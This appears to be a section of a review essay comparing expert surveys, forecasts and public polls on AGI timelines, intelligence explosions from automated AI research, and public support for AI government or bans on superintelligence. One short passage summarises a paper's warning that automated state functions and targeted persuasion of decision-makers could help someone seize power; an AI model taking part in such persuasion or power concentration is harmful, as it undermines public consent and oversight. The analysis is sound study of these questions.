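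Experts recently expected progress in mathematics and software to come later than it did, so their forecast of 2050 for AGI may also be too late. The same error may not apply to AGI, though, because mathematics and software are the fields where companies can train AI most easily. Murphy and colleagues noted that the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting about superintelligence.

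### Surveys that do ask about superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom (2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*) surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked the experts to assume that human-level machines existed, and then to estimate how likely it was that a machine would soon greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The experts thus expected superintelligence to follow, but few expected an intelligence explosion. Some of the groups surveyed were attendees at conferences on AGI or the theory of AI, who may take superintelligence more seriously than other researchers do.

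The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about superintelligence in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined superintelligence as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% thought it already existed, and 20.6% expected it in six to ten years. But 26.2% thought that recursive self-improvement with little human involvement already existed. Many of this last group evidently believe that self-improvement can begin well short of superintelligence.

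Even a random sample this small would have a margin of error of eight or nine points on that last figure. Researchers who answer a news site's online questionnaire may also differ from those who ignore it.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute defined the acceleration more precisely in a pilot survey. They asked how likely AI was to advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines gains from larger computers and better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters.

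They then asked people to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, reaching 20.5%. Most of the disagreement about acceleration was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research, which later tests can settle.

The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the likelihood of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained under every assumption METR tried, although assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to slow the effects on the world, even if AI itself progressed quickly.

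With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer could shift it noticeably. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive and some of the summary figures fragile.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. They disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might happen.

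*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that AI will probably take over most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could compress years of progress into months. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, are among its 22 authors, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper gives no probability for an intelligence explosion.

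In one calculation, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if AI did all the research, the return to research stayed at the average of recent estimates and nothing else slowed it down. Those estimates put λ, the gain from extra researchers, at 1.40, although it is usually below 1. Halving both λ and β keeps the return the same but lengthens the time to about 32 months.

The paper is not a survey, and because its signatories chose to write together, their agreement doesn't show how common their view is. Several work for companies that gain from the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful, though the same companies could also lose from the outside audits and limits on automated research that the signatories ask governments to consider. The paper is useful as testimony mainly because people with access to unpublished results were willing to sign it.

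Chan and colleagues also touch on the political claim. They warn that automating the main functions of the state could *reduce* the human support someone needs to seize power, and in the same passage they list targeted persuasion of decision-makers as a way to threaten existing institutions. Their claim is more cautious than Shah's, because it implies that consent and persuasion would still matter to some extent.

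### Why the dates are decades apart

The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates than either large survey. Its forecasters put the median arrival of a superhuman coder at 2027 or 2028 in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025).

| Who answered | Event | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
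| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

Much of the spread arises because the rows describe different events. The first row is about a superhuman coder, which automates one job at one kind of company, while the last row covers surgeons, plumbers and priests. A person could believe both without contradiction.

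The deeper disagreement is about what happens after coding is automated. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a fast feedback loop, so they think the later milestones will come soon after a superhuman coder. Someone who expects slow experiments or scarce data to hold research back could accept the same date for the coder and still expect the later milestones to take another twenty years.

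Such models are also sensitive to how their builders set them up. One of the forecasters gave a median of 2027 with a range of 2025 to 2039, and a May 2025 revision of the same model moved the median to 2029. By December, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's median for full automation of coding had moved by three to five years, more because of changes to the model than new evidence. It moved back in November 2026, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update by the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

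The results also depend on which experts are surveyed. AI Impacts draws its sample from published papers, and the leading companies now publish less, so their staff are probably under-represented. Those staff see the newest systems first, though they also have the strongest reasons to believe in them. The answers from December 2024 also don't reflect any models released since.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecaster, found that every group had moved its forecast dates for AGI earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. This shared shift is better evidence than any single date because it does not depend on one questionnaire, but it is still weak evidence because the groups read the same news and one another's forecasts.

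### Whether people would accept government by AI

Some polls have found strong support for replacing politicians with AI. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of British respondents were against the idea and 60% of Americans did not approve.

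Two years earlier, the same university had asked Europeans whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were in favour. The polls did not cover all the same countries, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. The 2021 question involved reducing the number of politicians, which many people would welcome regardless of what replaced them. Both polls also predate ChatGPT, so few respondents had talked to a capable AI.

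People accept AI for some decisions but not others. In IE University's 2024 poll, 79% of Europeans supported using AI for jobs such as managing traffic, but 64% opposed using it to decide on parole. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found a similar pattern in the United States, where most people were open to AI looking for fraud in benefit claims but wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. The public seems more willing to accept AI when people agree on the objective than when they disagree about it.

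Many Americans also doubt that relying on AI would improve their judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 39% of the public expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions over the next twenty years, and 37% expected it to make them better. Among experts, 58% expected an improvement.

Even overwhelming support for an AI parliament would not show that power no longer needs consent. People who tell a pollster they would give seats to a machine are consenting to a new form of government, and they could later change their minds. Supporting Shah's conclusion would require a system that kept governing after polls showed the public had turned against it. A hypothetical question cannot test that, and the answers cannot reflect what people would learn from living under such a system, for example that nobody could explain why it had refused their claim.

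### Whether people want superintelligence built

In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

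Both organisations campaign for restrictions, and the words "superhuman" and "smarter than humans" may lead people to imagine something dangerous. The American figure also combines people who want superintelligence never built with people who would allow it after proof of safety, and who might accept it next year if they believed the proof. Still, only a very large change of wording would turn 5% into a majority.

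SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In the poll, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for people to control. But 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

These answers are consistent, because a product can be useful today even if its successors would be dangerous. But AI companies can respond to what their customers do and ignore what the same people tell pollsters. Someone who wants superintelligence banned but pays for a chatbot every month helps to fund the research they object to, though one person cancelling would make almost no difference to that research. Such opposition starts to limit the companies only when voters, legislators or enough customers act on it together.
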